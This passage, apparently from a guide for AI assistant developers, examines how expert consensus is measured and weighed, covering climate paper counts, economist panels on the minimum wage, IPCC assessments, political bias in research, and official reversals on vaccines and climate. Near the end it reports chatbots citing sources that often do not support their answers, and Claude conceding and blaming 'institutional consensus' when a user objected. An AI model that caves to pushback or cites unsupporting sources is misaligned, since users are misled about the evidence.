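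| Abstracts stating that humans are the main cause, among all abstracts | 64 of 11,944 | 0.5% |
| The same, among abstracts that put a size on the human share | 64 of 73 | 88% |

Critics objected because Cook and colleagues defined the consensus as the view that humans cause most global warming, but also counted abstracts that only stated or implied that humans contribute to it. Only 64 abstracts met the strict definition. The critics read those and accepted 41, or 0.3% of the full sample.

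They had a point about the definition. We can't tell from an abstract that mentions emissions "contributing" to climate change whether its authors think humans are the main cause, so 97.1% is a looser figure than people usually take it to be. But 0.3% is far more misleading, because it depends on counting a paper about measuring polar ice by radar as a failure to endorse the consensus. By that standard, hardly any astronomers would count as endorsing the view that the Earth goes round the Sun.

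Cook and colleagues replied that scientists rarely restate what their field already accepts. To check, they emailed 8,547 of the papers' authors and asked them to rate their own work, judging the whole paper instead of the abstract. They received usable ratings from 1,189 authors, covering 2,142 papers. Judged by their abstracts, 62.5% of these papers took no clear position, but the authors put only 35.5% in that group. Among the papers that did take a position according to their authors, 97.2% endorsed human causation. The volunteers who rated the abstracts believed in the consensus themselves, which might have led them to overcount endorsements, but the authors reported more endorsements than the volunteers had. They also reported more rejections, 39 instead of 12. Only 14% of the authors replied, so their ratings may not represent those of the rest.

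A deeper problem is that about three quarters of the endorsements were only implied, as in a paper on storing carbon in soil to limit warming. Researchers who write such papers probably rely on climate scientists for the cause of warming, so thousands of endorsing papers represent far fewer independent checks.

*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas 2021) repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. In a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 papers, four were sceptical. A separate search for words that tend to appear in sceptical papers found 28. "Greater than 99%" is a share of all papers, including those with no position. Counted that way, the earlier result would have been 99.3%, so most of the apparent rise from 97% comes from the change of denominator. The share of sceptical papers did fall, from about seven in 1,000 to about one.

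Counting studies works less well when researchers disagree about what a paper shows. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, reviewed American research on the minimum wage and found that a clear majority of estimates pointed to job losses. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from a think tank close to the labour movement, reports a review that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both counts can be accurate, because a study that finds a very small loss counts as "job losses" if the reviewer sorts by direction and as "little or no job loss" if the reviewer sorts by size. An assistant that quoted only one of these counts would be unintentionally taking a side.

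### Surveying researchers

Researchers can survey experts instead of inferring their views from what they publish. They draw up a list of experts, send them a question and count the replies. The result depends heavily on who is on the list, how the question is worded and who answers.

Even on a settled question, measured agreement depends on which experts are surveyed. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* describes a 2009 survey of Earth scientists by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman. About 80% of all respondents thought humans were causing global warming, compared with 97.4% of actively publishing climate scientists, a group of fewer than 80 people. Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey in *Consensus revisited* (2021) and found agreement ranging from 91% to 100%, depending on expertise. Agreement was 98.7% among 153 people whose climate expertise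 they had independently confirmed, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in five years. Whether the narrowest group is the right one to ask is a separate question.

The repeat survey also used a stricter question. In 2009, Doran and Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing temperatures. Someone could answer yes while thinking the sun did more. Myers and colleagues asked whether the Earth was warming *mostly* because of human activity, so their figure is directly relevant to the question users usually ask.

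Low response rates are harder to fix. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 experts, 300 reply, and 240 of those, or 80%, agree with a claim. The views of the other 700 are unknown, so the share of all 1,000 who agree could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 700 agree, to 94%, if all of them do.

In general, if a share r of the experts reply and a share a of the repliers agree, the true level of agreement lies between ra and ra + (1 − r). This range is 1 − r wide, so inviting more experts narrows it only if a larger share of them reply. The margin of error that pollsters quote, about 4.5 points here, covers only random sampling error. It is calculated as if the experts who replied were like those who didn't.

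The extreme cases are unlikely because all 700 people who didn't reply would have to hold the same view. If half of them agreed with the claim, the true level of agreement would be 59%. Researchers can make a better guess if they record who answered late, since late repliers nearly didn't answer at all. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues provide such a record in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Most of the scientists got the email from a colleague at their own institution, and answering took about ten seconds.

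About a third of the scientists (33.9%) replied, which is high for this kind of work. Vickers and colleagues give response rates of 25% for the leading climate survey and 7% for a recent one on research integrity. Halfway through, 95.2% of the repliers agreed with the statement. By the end, after a reminder, the figure was 93.2%, so only about 89% of the late repliers agreed. If the scientists who never replied resemble the late ones, the true figure is about 91%. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 98%, so the estimate depends heavily on it, though it is at least a reasonable one.

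Nearly 7% of the scientists surveyed would not agree that a virus causes COVID-19, and Vickers and colleagues suggest several reasons that have little to do with doubting it. Some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that a virus triggered the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also caused it. Others may have enjoyed being contrary, or clicked the first option on the list, which was "strongly disagree". An assistant shouldn't describe everyone outside the majority in a survey as a dissenter with a rival theory.

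On the cause of global warming, the low response rates matter less than the bounds suggest, because climate scientists who ignore surveys still publish papers. If many of them were sceptics, the counts of papers should have included more than a handful of sceptical abstracts. There are few other questions on which surveys can be checked against published papers in this way.

### The Clark Center's panel of economists

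A standing panel avoids the problem of non-response by recruiting people who agree in advance to answer. The best known in economics is run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM). Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) studied the American panel's first year, when the top seven departments were equally represented and the members included men and women of different ages and political persuasions.

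The organisers write a statement and usually show members a draft so they can object to the wording. Members then choose from five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with "uncertain" in the middle, or decline to give an opinion. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a short comment. The center publishes the answers with the members' names.

It also publishes each result twice, once with all votes equal and once with each vote weighted by confidence. Suppose two economists agree with a confidence of 3 and one disagrees with a confidence of 9. Agreement is 67% when votes are equal but 40% when they are weighted, because the two who agree contribute 6 of the 15 points.

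Weighting answers by confidence makes sense if confidence reflects knowledge, and to some extent it does. Gordon and Dahl found that members were about 0.7 points more confident on their own subjects and about 1.2 points more confident on questions with a large research literature. But members who had worked in Washington were also half a point more confident, and those with doctorates from Chicago were 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley. Weighting therefore gives more influence both to specialists and to people who are simply sure of themselves. The unweighted result is easier to explain to a user and probably safer to quote.

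Gordon and Dahl found broad consensus across 80 questions and no sign of rival camps. Only 6% of responses took the opposite side from the majority, and disagreement was rarest on questions with plenty of research. But they defined consensus generously. They counted one question about the Federal Reserve as consensus, with 54% disagreeing and 41% uncertain, because nobody agreed with the statement.

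Three polls on the minimum wage show how much the measured agreement among economists depends on the statement they are given. The 2013 tallies come from National Review (2021), and the 2015 tallies come from the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* and Chicago Booth. The 2021 tallies come from *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021), published by FEE, a free-market group.

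| Year | Statement, in short | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 34% | 24% | 32% |
| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would make low-wage employment "substantially lower" | 26% | Nearly 40% | 24% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower low-wage employment "in many states" | 45% | 33% | 14% |

Economists' comments suggest that much of their apparent rise in concern about a $15 minimum wage between 2015 and 2021 occurred because the 2021 question left out the word "substantially". In 2015 Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote in the Clark Center poll, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." Six years later he expected "some effect" and again doubted that it would be large. Abhijit Banerjee, also of MIT, asked whether a 1% fall in employment after wages had doubled would count as a yes or a no. Since September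 2022 the Clark Center has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear even if experts might dispute the size.

The same 2021 poll has produced at least three headline figures. Bloomberg reported that 45% agreed. FEE objected that this hid how few disagreed. FEE then excluded everyone who was uncertain or hadn't answered, and reported 76% agreement. The Cato Institute gave 50%, which is probably the confidence-weighted result. All three figures come from a panel of 43 economists, three of whom didn't answer, so one economist's vote is worth more than two percentage points. An assistant can avoid the problem by stating in one sentence what share of the panel gave each answer.

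Panels can also find clear agreement, sometimes on points the left dislikes. The New Zealand Initiative's *Finding consensus* reports that 82% of a panel of senior New Zealand economists said rent controls had not improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. The Initiative is a free-market think tank that helped run the poll, but the Chicago panel had earlier answered the same question in much the same way. The question did not cover whether rent control helps tenants who already have a controlled flat, which is what many of its supporters care about.

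### Surveys of ordinary economists

The Clark Center's panel is small and distinguished, so it may not represent the thousands of economists who teach at ordinary universities or work for governments. Surveys of the wider profession have found more agreement on the minimum wage. According to Freakonomics, 90% of members of the American Economic Association agreed in 1976 that raising the minimum wage reduces employment among young and less-skilled workers, and 80% of economists still did in 1990.

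Some economists have changed their minds because of research since Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey, but the gap between 90% and the panel's 26% in 2015 is not a reliable measure of that change. The older surveys counted people who agreed only with provisos, offered no "uncertain" option and didn't specify a substantial effect. Excluding the uncertain respondents from the panel's 2021 result, as FEE did, gives 76% agreement, close to the 80% of 1990. That comparison is also unreliable, since the 2021 statement was about more than doubling the federal minimum.

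Sponsored surveys need more care. The Employment Policies Institute (2022), which campaigns against minimum wage increases, reported that 62% of the economists it surveyed opposed a $15 federal minimum. Conservative Daily News' *Almost Three Quarters Of Economists Say A $15 Minimum Wage* describes a 2019 survey sent to 916 economists. Of those who replied, 74% opposed the $15 minimum, but only about 22% replied. The share among all 916 could be anywhere from 16% to 94%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Opposition is also a judgment about policy, so neither figure measures what economists think would happen to employment.

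Local polls have some of the same wording problems. *Minimum Wage*, a poll of economists in Ohio, used the statement that a $15 minimum would significantly increase unemployment. One respondent objected that the organisers presumably meant "reduce employment". Higher pay can lead more people to look for work, which raises unemployment even if no job disappears.

### Formal assessments

For a formal assessment, an institution appoints specialists to read the research and agree on a written judgment. The IPCC's reports are the leading example. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC selects a team to assess the published papers and write a draft. Other experts and then governments comment on the draft, and the authors must respond to every comment. Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, with authors present to block wording that contradicts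 the chapters. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and received about 78,000 comments.

IPCC assessments express agreement as a graded statement, not as a percentage of scientists. Harper (2021), in *New research shows the scientific consensus has strengthened since 2009*, traces how the wording became more certain. In 1996 the IPCC wrote cautiously that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence on the climate. Its next-to-last round of reports called it "extremely likely" that humans were the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century, and in 2021 it called human influence an established fact. Counts of papers barely reflect this change, because most authors had accepted human influence by the early 1990s, when the evidence was still much weaker.

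An assessment is usually the best single source for an assistant, because its authors have had to weigh the evidence and not just vote on it. But full rounds are six or seven years apart, and readers learn little about how many authors had doubts. Because the authors have to agree, they also tend to favour statements that nobody will dispute. The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the ocean, because the authors did not think the published research supported a number. The report explained the omission, but many people quoted the projected range without explaining it.

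Oil exporters and low-lying island states both have to accept each line of the summary, which probably makes it blander more often than it makes it alarmist. Critics still often suspect governments of rewriting the science during the final approval. The National Academies' 2016 report on genetically modified crops also came from a committee, though it didn't need government approval, so an assistant shouldn't cite it as a measure of what share of scientists agree.

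### Asking for probabilities about Covid-19

All the surveys so far asked people whether they agreed with a statement. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts how likely each explanation for the origin of Covid-19 was. They invited 1,138 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 (15%) in 47 countries. To protect people from pressure, they collected answers anonymously and left out countries that the organisation Freedom House rates "not free". That excluded China, whose scientists may know more than anyone about the first cases but could hardly speak freely about them.

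The average probability of a natural origin was 77%, but the median was 90%, so half the experts gave at least that figure. A quarter put it above 95%, while a smaller group thought a natural origin unlikely and lowered the average. About four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not. A yes-or-no question would have produced only that last result, without showing how confident the majority was.

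Probabilities are easy to misreport. If experts give a natural origin a 77% chance on average, that does not mean 77% of them believe in it. Ten experts would produce that average if they all said 77%, but also if they were badly split, with seven certain of a natural origin and three giving it about 23%. The median, or the share of experts on each side of 50%, helps distinguish the two cases.

Critics attacked the survey from the start, and Medical Brief reports that some called it a "fake study". They complained that invited experts could suggest others, which risks filling a sample with like-minded people. The questionnaire also listed a paper that doesn't exist, and about a third of the respondents claimed to know it. That is embarrassing, though it may reflect careless box-ticking more than ignorance of virology. Ackerman and colleagues found no significant difference in beliefs between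 experts who knew at least four of the listed studies and those who knew fewer. The response rate is a larger weakness. Because the nonrespondents' views are unknown, the average among all 1,138 experts could in principle be as low as 11% or as high as 97%, so an assistant should treat 77% as a rough guide to expert opinion.

### What to state with an agreement figure

An assistant that gives a figure for expert agreement should add, in a sentence or two, who was asked, what they were asked, when, and how many answered. On the cause of warming, it could say that 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts in a survey published in 2021 said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, and that about a quarter of the scientists invited to such surveys reply. If the figure comes from a count of papers, the assistant should say so and give the denominator, because "97% of papers" is wrong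 if two thirds of the papers took no position and were left out of the percentage.

On the minimum wage, an assistant could say that in 2021 a panel of 43 prominent American economists was asked whether a $15 federal minimum would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states, and that 45% agreed, 14% disagreed and a third were uncertain. The date matters because one member, David Autor of MIT, was especially nervous about such an increase during the pandemic, and because prices have since risen by roughly a quarter, which makes $15 a smaller increase now than it was then.

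"Nearly all climate scientists agree" is accurate enough for a first answer to a quick question about the climate, provided the assistant can supply the details when asked. The first answer should include the details when the experts are divided or few of them responded to the survey. On many questions, nobody has run a survey. The assistant should then describe the research and say that it knows of no figure, because a language model can easily make up a plausible percentage.

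## Whose agreement counts as evidence

Even a well-run survey only measures how many experts agree. How strong that agreement is as evidence depends on how they reached it, and many people who reject a consensus are really objecting to how it formed. They suspect, occasionally correctly, that the experts copied one another, share a political outlook or depend on the same funder.

### How independence adds weight

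Suppose nine experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. The chance that exactly k are right is C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of nine. Adding this up for k from five to nine gives about 90%, so the majority is right more often than any one of the experts.

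Now suppose all nine took their answer from one textbook, which is right 70% of the time. They are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the other eight experts add no evidence beyond the first. If they instead relied on three independent, equally reliable textbooks, with three experts using each, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

The size of the majority matters too. If the two answers start out equally likely and nine independent experts, each right 70% of the time, all choose the same one, the odds in its favour are (7/3)^9, or about 2,000 to 1. If they split five to four, four votes on each side cancel and the odds are 7 to 3, the same as after asking one expert. If their training misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and asking more of them makes it even less likely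 to be right.

Experts read each other's work, so they are never fully independent. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a second expert's agreement can still add support for a claim, but only if that expert was more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers would agree either way, so even a thousand of them add no support beyond the guru's own opinion.

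A researcher's agreement with a colleague can count as evidence even if the researcher doesn't repeat the colleague's work. Suppose the colleague's conclusions are right 70% of the time, and the researcher checks them and endorses 95% of the correct ones but only half of the wrong ones. A conclusion the researcher endorses is then about 82% likely to be right. Ordinary scientific criticism can therefore make agreement informative even among people who all know each other.

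### Goldman's advice to novices

Goldman asked how someone who can't judge a subject might choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' track records, replies to critics and credentials, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, and signs of bias or conflicts of interest.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considered this a legitimate but fallible clue. An expert's interests are easier to check. He cites a study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

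Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can check whether it happens on the predicted day, and someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something. Track records work poorly for the minimum wage, where no event shows as clearly who was right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up this project, partly because such clues won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgment. That seems too pessimistic about easy cases. An assistant can find out in seconds who paid for a study or what its author predicted ten years ago, which few novices would bother to do. But Goldman admits that a bias shared by a whole discipline is hard for an outsider to detect, since the other experts and the people who award credentials may share it.

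### Miller's three conditions

In *When is consensus knowledge based*, the philosopher Boaz Miller objects that Goldman's test undervalues teamwork. Scientists who divide up the work and argue over the results depend heavily on each other, which often makes them more reliable. Miller argues that outsiders can rely on an agreement if the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. He sets three conditions for accepting that explanation, each of which a field can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

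For agreement to count as evidence, the experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, which Miller calls social calibration. As a counterexample, he cites the population policy document that governments agreed to in Cairo in 1994, in which phrases like "women's empowerment" were vague enough for everyone to sign. Different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the same conclusion, and nobody may ignore or suppress evidence against it. Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse, including in who pays them.

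Miller defends the last condition with an imaginary case in which many kinds of study, from epidemiology to the chemistry of smoke, find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The evidence looks excellent until someone discovers that tobacco companies supported every study.

Real cases are usually less sinister. For about thirty years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a cheap cure. These separate influences all favored the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

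Expert agreement on the cause of global warming does well by Miller's standards. The lines of evidence are varied, and the researchers work in rival countries, some of which depend on oil sales.

### Political imbalance among academics

Conservatives have long complained that universities lack political diversity. Jussim (2023), a psychologist and critic of the imbalance, cites a report that more than 90% of social psychologists identify as liberal. In *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) describe how this could lead researchers to exaggerate effects that support liberal views, overlook other explanations for them and scrutinise unwelcome results more harshly. If it does, reviewers with the same politics are poorly placed to notice, and their approval is weaker evidence for the findings than it should be.

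For *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, James Manzi had language models rate the politics of about 600,000 abstracts. Roughly 90% of the politically relevant ones leaned left, and every discipline's average was left of centre in every year. PsyPost's *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* points out that abstracts can sound more ideological than the papers behind them, that the ratings applied an American political scale to the whole world, and that the models have their own biases. A left-leaning finding can also be true, so the count doesn't show that the literature is wrong.

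A more specific reason for concern is Jelveh's (2024) finding that economists' estimates tend to fit their politics. One such estimate is how much high earners' taxable income falls when their tax rate rises. Going from the most left-wing estimate to the most right-wing one lowers the implied best tax rate on top incomes from 77% to 60%. In an earlier version of the paper, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) conceded that something other than ideology might explain part of the pattern. Economics at least has enough people on both sides for readers to see the range of estimates.

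An experiment on immigration seemed to show this bias directly. After stating their views on immigration law, researchers in 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects on public support than anti-immigration teams, mainly because they analysed the data differently. The difference between a typical anti-immigration team and a typical pro-immigration team was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. City Journal noted that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones.

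The result may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the teams' disciplines effectively dropped four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Including them made the effect statistically insignificant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, adds that the effect was absent from 81 of the 84 analyses Auspurg and Brüderl ran. Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that nothing needed correcting, and complained that their critics had checked more than ten studies and never found one that held up.

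In the original paper, the average estimates of the three kinds of team were all close to zero before any adjustments, and the large gap appeared only once the analysis controlled for discipline. With so few anti-immigration teams, a handful of cases can decide the result. So an assistant shouldn't cite either the experiment or the criticism as proof of whether ideology shapes findings.

There is also direct evidence against the charge. If liberal psychologists were letting through weak results that suit their politics, those results should fail more often when someone repeats the study. Reinero (2020), in *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, reports no serious evidence of this in 194 psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. People from across the political spectrum rated the papers' slant, and slant did not predict failure to replicate.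 PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* notes that the sample was limited to studies with replication data. Replication also can't detect bias in which questions researchers ask, because a study of a one-sided question may still replicate.

Academics, who are mostly liberal, have also reached conclusions that much of the left dislikes, including that genetically modified food is as safe as other food. In the physical sciences, measurements leave less room for politics to affect the conclusions. John Christy and Roy Spencer, two of the best-known critics of mainstream climate science, keep their own satellite record of temperatures. It also shows the lower atmosphere warming, by about 0.15 degrees Celsius a decade since 1979, though somewhat less than other records do.

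The imbalance therefore matters more where researchers have to make many debatable choices and nearly all of them would welcome the same answer. On those questions, an assistant should give their agreement less weight and look for work by critics. If there is a 10% chance that a shared bias has led a whole field to the wrong answer, no number of agreeing experts from that field can make the claim more than 90% certain, though a claim that is 90% certain is still much more likely to be true than false.

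### Economists and the name on a statement

Experts may also agree with a statement because of who made it. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge 15 statements by prominent economists. Participants saw the same wording for each statement, but with a mainstream economist's name, the name of someone less mainstream, or no name.

Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3%, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). Removing the name altogether reduced agreement by 11.3%, about a third of a standard deviation. The first effect is small and the second a little larger. Yet 82% of participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

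Javdani and Chang attribute their results to both ideological bias and deference to authority. Deference looks like the stronger influence, since economists agreed less with an anonymous statement than with one credited to an unorthodox source. An expert who defers in this way is partly repeating someone else's opinion, which makes a count of experts weaker evidence. This is so even if it is sensible to use the author's reputation as a clue, as Goldman recommends novices do. The statements were also broad quotations on subjects such as globalisation and fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that economists misread data according to who collected it.

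Javdani and Chang also describe a reanalysis of the Clark Center's early polls, in which Gordon and Dahl had found no opposing camps. The reanalysis also showed that economists share many views, but it found a consistent ideological dimension in their answers, related to their party ties and social networks.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Official bodies usually repeat what researchers have found, but recently some have not. On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously told parents that studies showed no link, but it now told them that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the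 change himself. The CDC kept the old heading, with an asterisk, under an agreement with a Republican senator.

No study can rule out every possible effect, however small. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even the least favourable end of that range would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children. Saying that a link between the vaccine and autism is "not ruled out" is literally correct but leaves most parents with a false impression.

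The CDC had a narrower point about other vaccines. In 2012 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to judge whether the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine was linked to autism. But a 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no increase in autism with exposure to the aluminium in infant vaccines. In December 2025, three weeks after the CDC's change, a World Health Organization committee reviewed the newer research and again concluded that vaccines do not cause autism.

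So the CDC changed its position without a discovery to explain it, on the orders of an official who had campaigned against vaccines for years. By Goldman's standards, its disagreement with other health bodies carries little weight. An assistant asked about vaccines and autism should say that large studies have found no link, and mention the CDC's text if the user is likely to have seen it.

### The Energy Department's climate report

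In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five researchers, including Christy and Spencer, whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming and that it does less economic harm than people commonly believe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the review when it proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding is the legal basis for many American climate rules.

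More than 85 climate scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selective quotation and errors. Because the scientists volunteered, their number doesn't measure opinion in the field, but their objections were specific enough for others to check. Later that month, the US National Academies published their own assessment and called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". Some of the five's criticisms had mainstream support. For example, Zeke Hausfather had argued years earlier that researchers should stop presenting the most extreme emissions scenario as the expected future, but he objected to how the five used his work.

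The department disbanded the group that September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a balance of views. The EPA revoked its finding in February anyway, but based the decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on the five researchers' science. A user who hears that the government "no longer thinks greenhouse gases are dangerous" could easily mistake this legal decision for a scientific one, so an assistant should explain the difference.

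### Youth gender medicine

Researchers sometimes disagree among themselves, not only with politicians. For example, respected medical bodies disagree about treatment for adolescents who identify as a different sex from their birth sex. The main treatments in dispute are puberty blockers (drugs that pause puberty) and the hormones some patients take afterwards.

In England, the paediatrician Hilary Cass reviewed gender services for children and young people for the National Health Service and reported in 2024. For her review, researchers at the University of York rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers as high quality. The health service stopped prescribing blockers routinely, and the government banned new private prescriptions for under-18s. Sweden and Finland had already become more cautious. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for treatment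 in 2023 and ordered a new review of the evidence. Medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland issued a guideline in 2025 that allows blockers case by case.

The York team found that most guidelines drew on two earlier ones, from the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, which had also influenced each other. A list of a dozen supportive medical organisations may therefore represent far fewer independent judgments. Cass's critics reply that doctors often treat children on evidence of similar quality, that a low rating for evidence doesn't mean the treatment fails, and that withholding treatment can also do harm.

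Positions on gender-related treatment for young people are still changing. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised surgeons to delay gender-related operations until patients are at least 19. The same month, British officials paused a planned trial of puberty blockers after the medicines regulator raised safety concerns.

An assistant should call the question contested and tell users that independent reviews have mostly found the evidence of benefit to be weak. It should also explain that weak evidence of benefit isn't proof of harm. Some on the left will dislike the first point, and some on the right will dislike the second. Much of what remains is a judgment about which mistake would be worse for a particular child, and counting the organisations that agree can't settle it.

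### When the government is also the customer

A company that sells an assistant to federal agencies, under rules requiring "truth-seeking" models, has a reason to avoid contradicting those agencies. Regulators can put similar pressure on companies that don't sell to them. The simplest policy would be to follow the official position. One argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company.

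Voters have authority over what the government does, but an election doesn't change whether vaccines cause autism. Deferring to each national authority is also unworkable for an assistant that people use in many countries, because the assistant would tell Americans one thing about a vaccine and Canadians another.

Users still need to know what an agency recommends. A parent may ask about the official vaccine schedule because a school or an insurer uses it, and the assistant should report it accurately. If the research supports a different conclusion, the assistant should say so separately, naming the agency and giving the date of its statement. An agency can reasonably have its own copy of an assistant follow its procedures, but that copy should give staff the same account of the evidence that everyone else gets.

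An assistant also shouldn't assume that researchers are right whenever a government disagrees with them. In 2025 the US health department published a review of youth gender medicine that was sceptical of the treatments. The administration had obvious political motives, but the review's conclusion that the evidence was weak matched that of reviewers in England and Sweden who had no such motives. An assistant should ask of an official report, as of any other, who wrote it, who chose them, what evidence they used and whether people with different interests reached the same conclusion.

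This matters in practice for developers because an assistant that searches the web and automatically treats government sites as reliable would have started repeating the CDC's new claim the day it appeared.

### Just Facts' test of chatbots

Some sceptics think assistants already defer too much to institutions that lean left. In August 2026 Just Facts, an American research organisation, published a test meant to show the effect of this deference. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026), by Just Facts' president, James Agresti, describes 100 multiple-choice questions put to paid versions of four assistants. Some questions were designed to draw out falsehoods common on the left, such as exaggerated figures for child hunger, and others to draw out falsehoods common on the right, such as Donald Trump's claim that the United States spends more per pupil than any other country.

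| Assistant | Correct on questions aimed at right-wing falsehoods | Correct on questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 81% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 84% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 80% |

The last column is a calculation. Agresti's reported total of 74 wrong answers and the percentages fit a test with 33 questions aimed at the right and 67 aimed at the left. Overall the four did about equally well, differing mainly in which side's errors they made. Only ChatGPT's gap between the two sides was statistically significant.

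Just Facts wrote both the questions and the answer key. It also chose the five academics it asked to review the study. Four replied, all favourably. To its credit, it wrote down its methods before starting and published the questions, answers and supporting documents, so anyone can dispute an item. But nobody has a complete list of political falsehoods from which to draw a fair sample, and another author could have produced a different gap by choosing other falsehoods.

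Another examiner found the same direction of bias. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked the same four assistants more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Matching results from two organisations using separate questions are better evidence than either result alone, and developers should take the pattern seriously. Just Facts also found that only 46% of the sources the assistants cited existed and supported the answer.

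The answer key matters most where the dispute is over which evidence counts. In a follow-up, Just Facts asked Claude about its answer to the question of whether more people had died in the vaccine group or the placebo group of the main Covid-19 vaccine trials. The answer in the key was "about the same", because only about 0.1% of each group died and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Claude had answered "vaccine", then added that real-world evidence had later "reversed" the finding. This was a poor answer because there was no real finding to reverse. Claude should have said that the trials had too few deaths to show a difference either way, and that much larger but more weakly designed studies of the public found far fewer Covid-19 deaths among vaccinated people.

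When Just Facts objected that such studies are less reliable than trials, Claude apologised and blamed its deference to "institutional consensus". Agresti treats this as a telling admission, but assistants often concede when users object. By Goldman's test, an assistant's agreement is not evidence for either side if it would have conceded whether or not the user was right.

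## What telling people about a consensus does to their beliefs

Expert agreement can be very good evidence for a claim without changing many people's minds. Researchers have tested its effect many times by showing people a consensus message, a statement of how many experts agree on a claim, and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, although the best-known 97% figure comes from a count of papers, not scientists.

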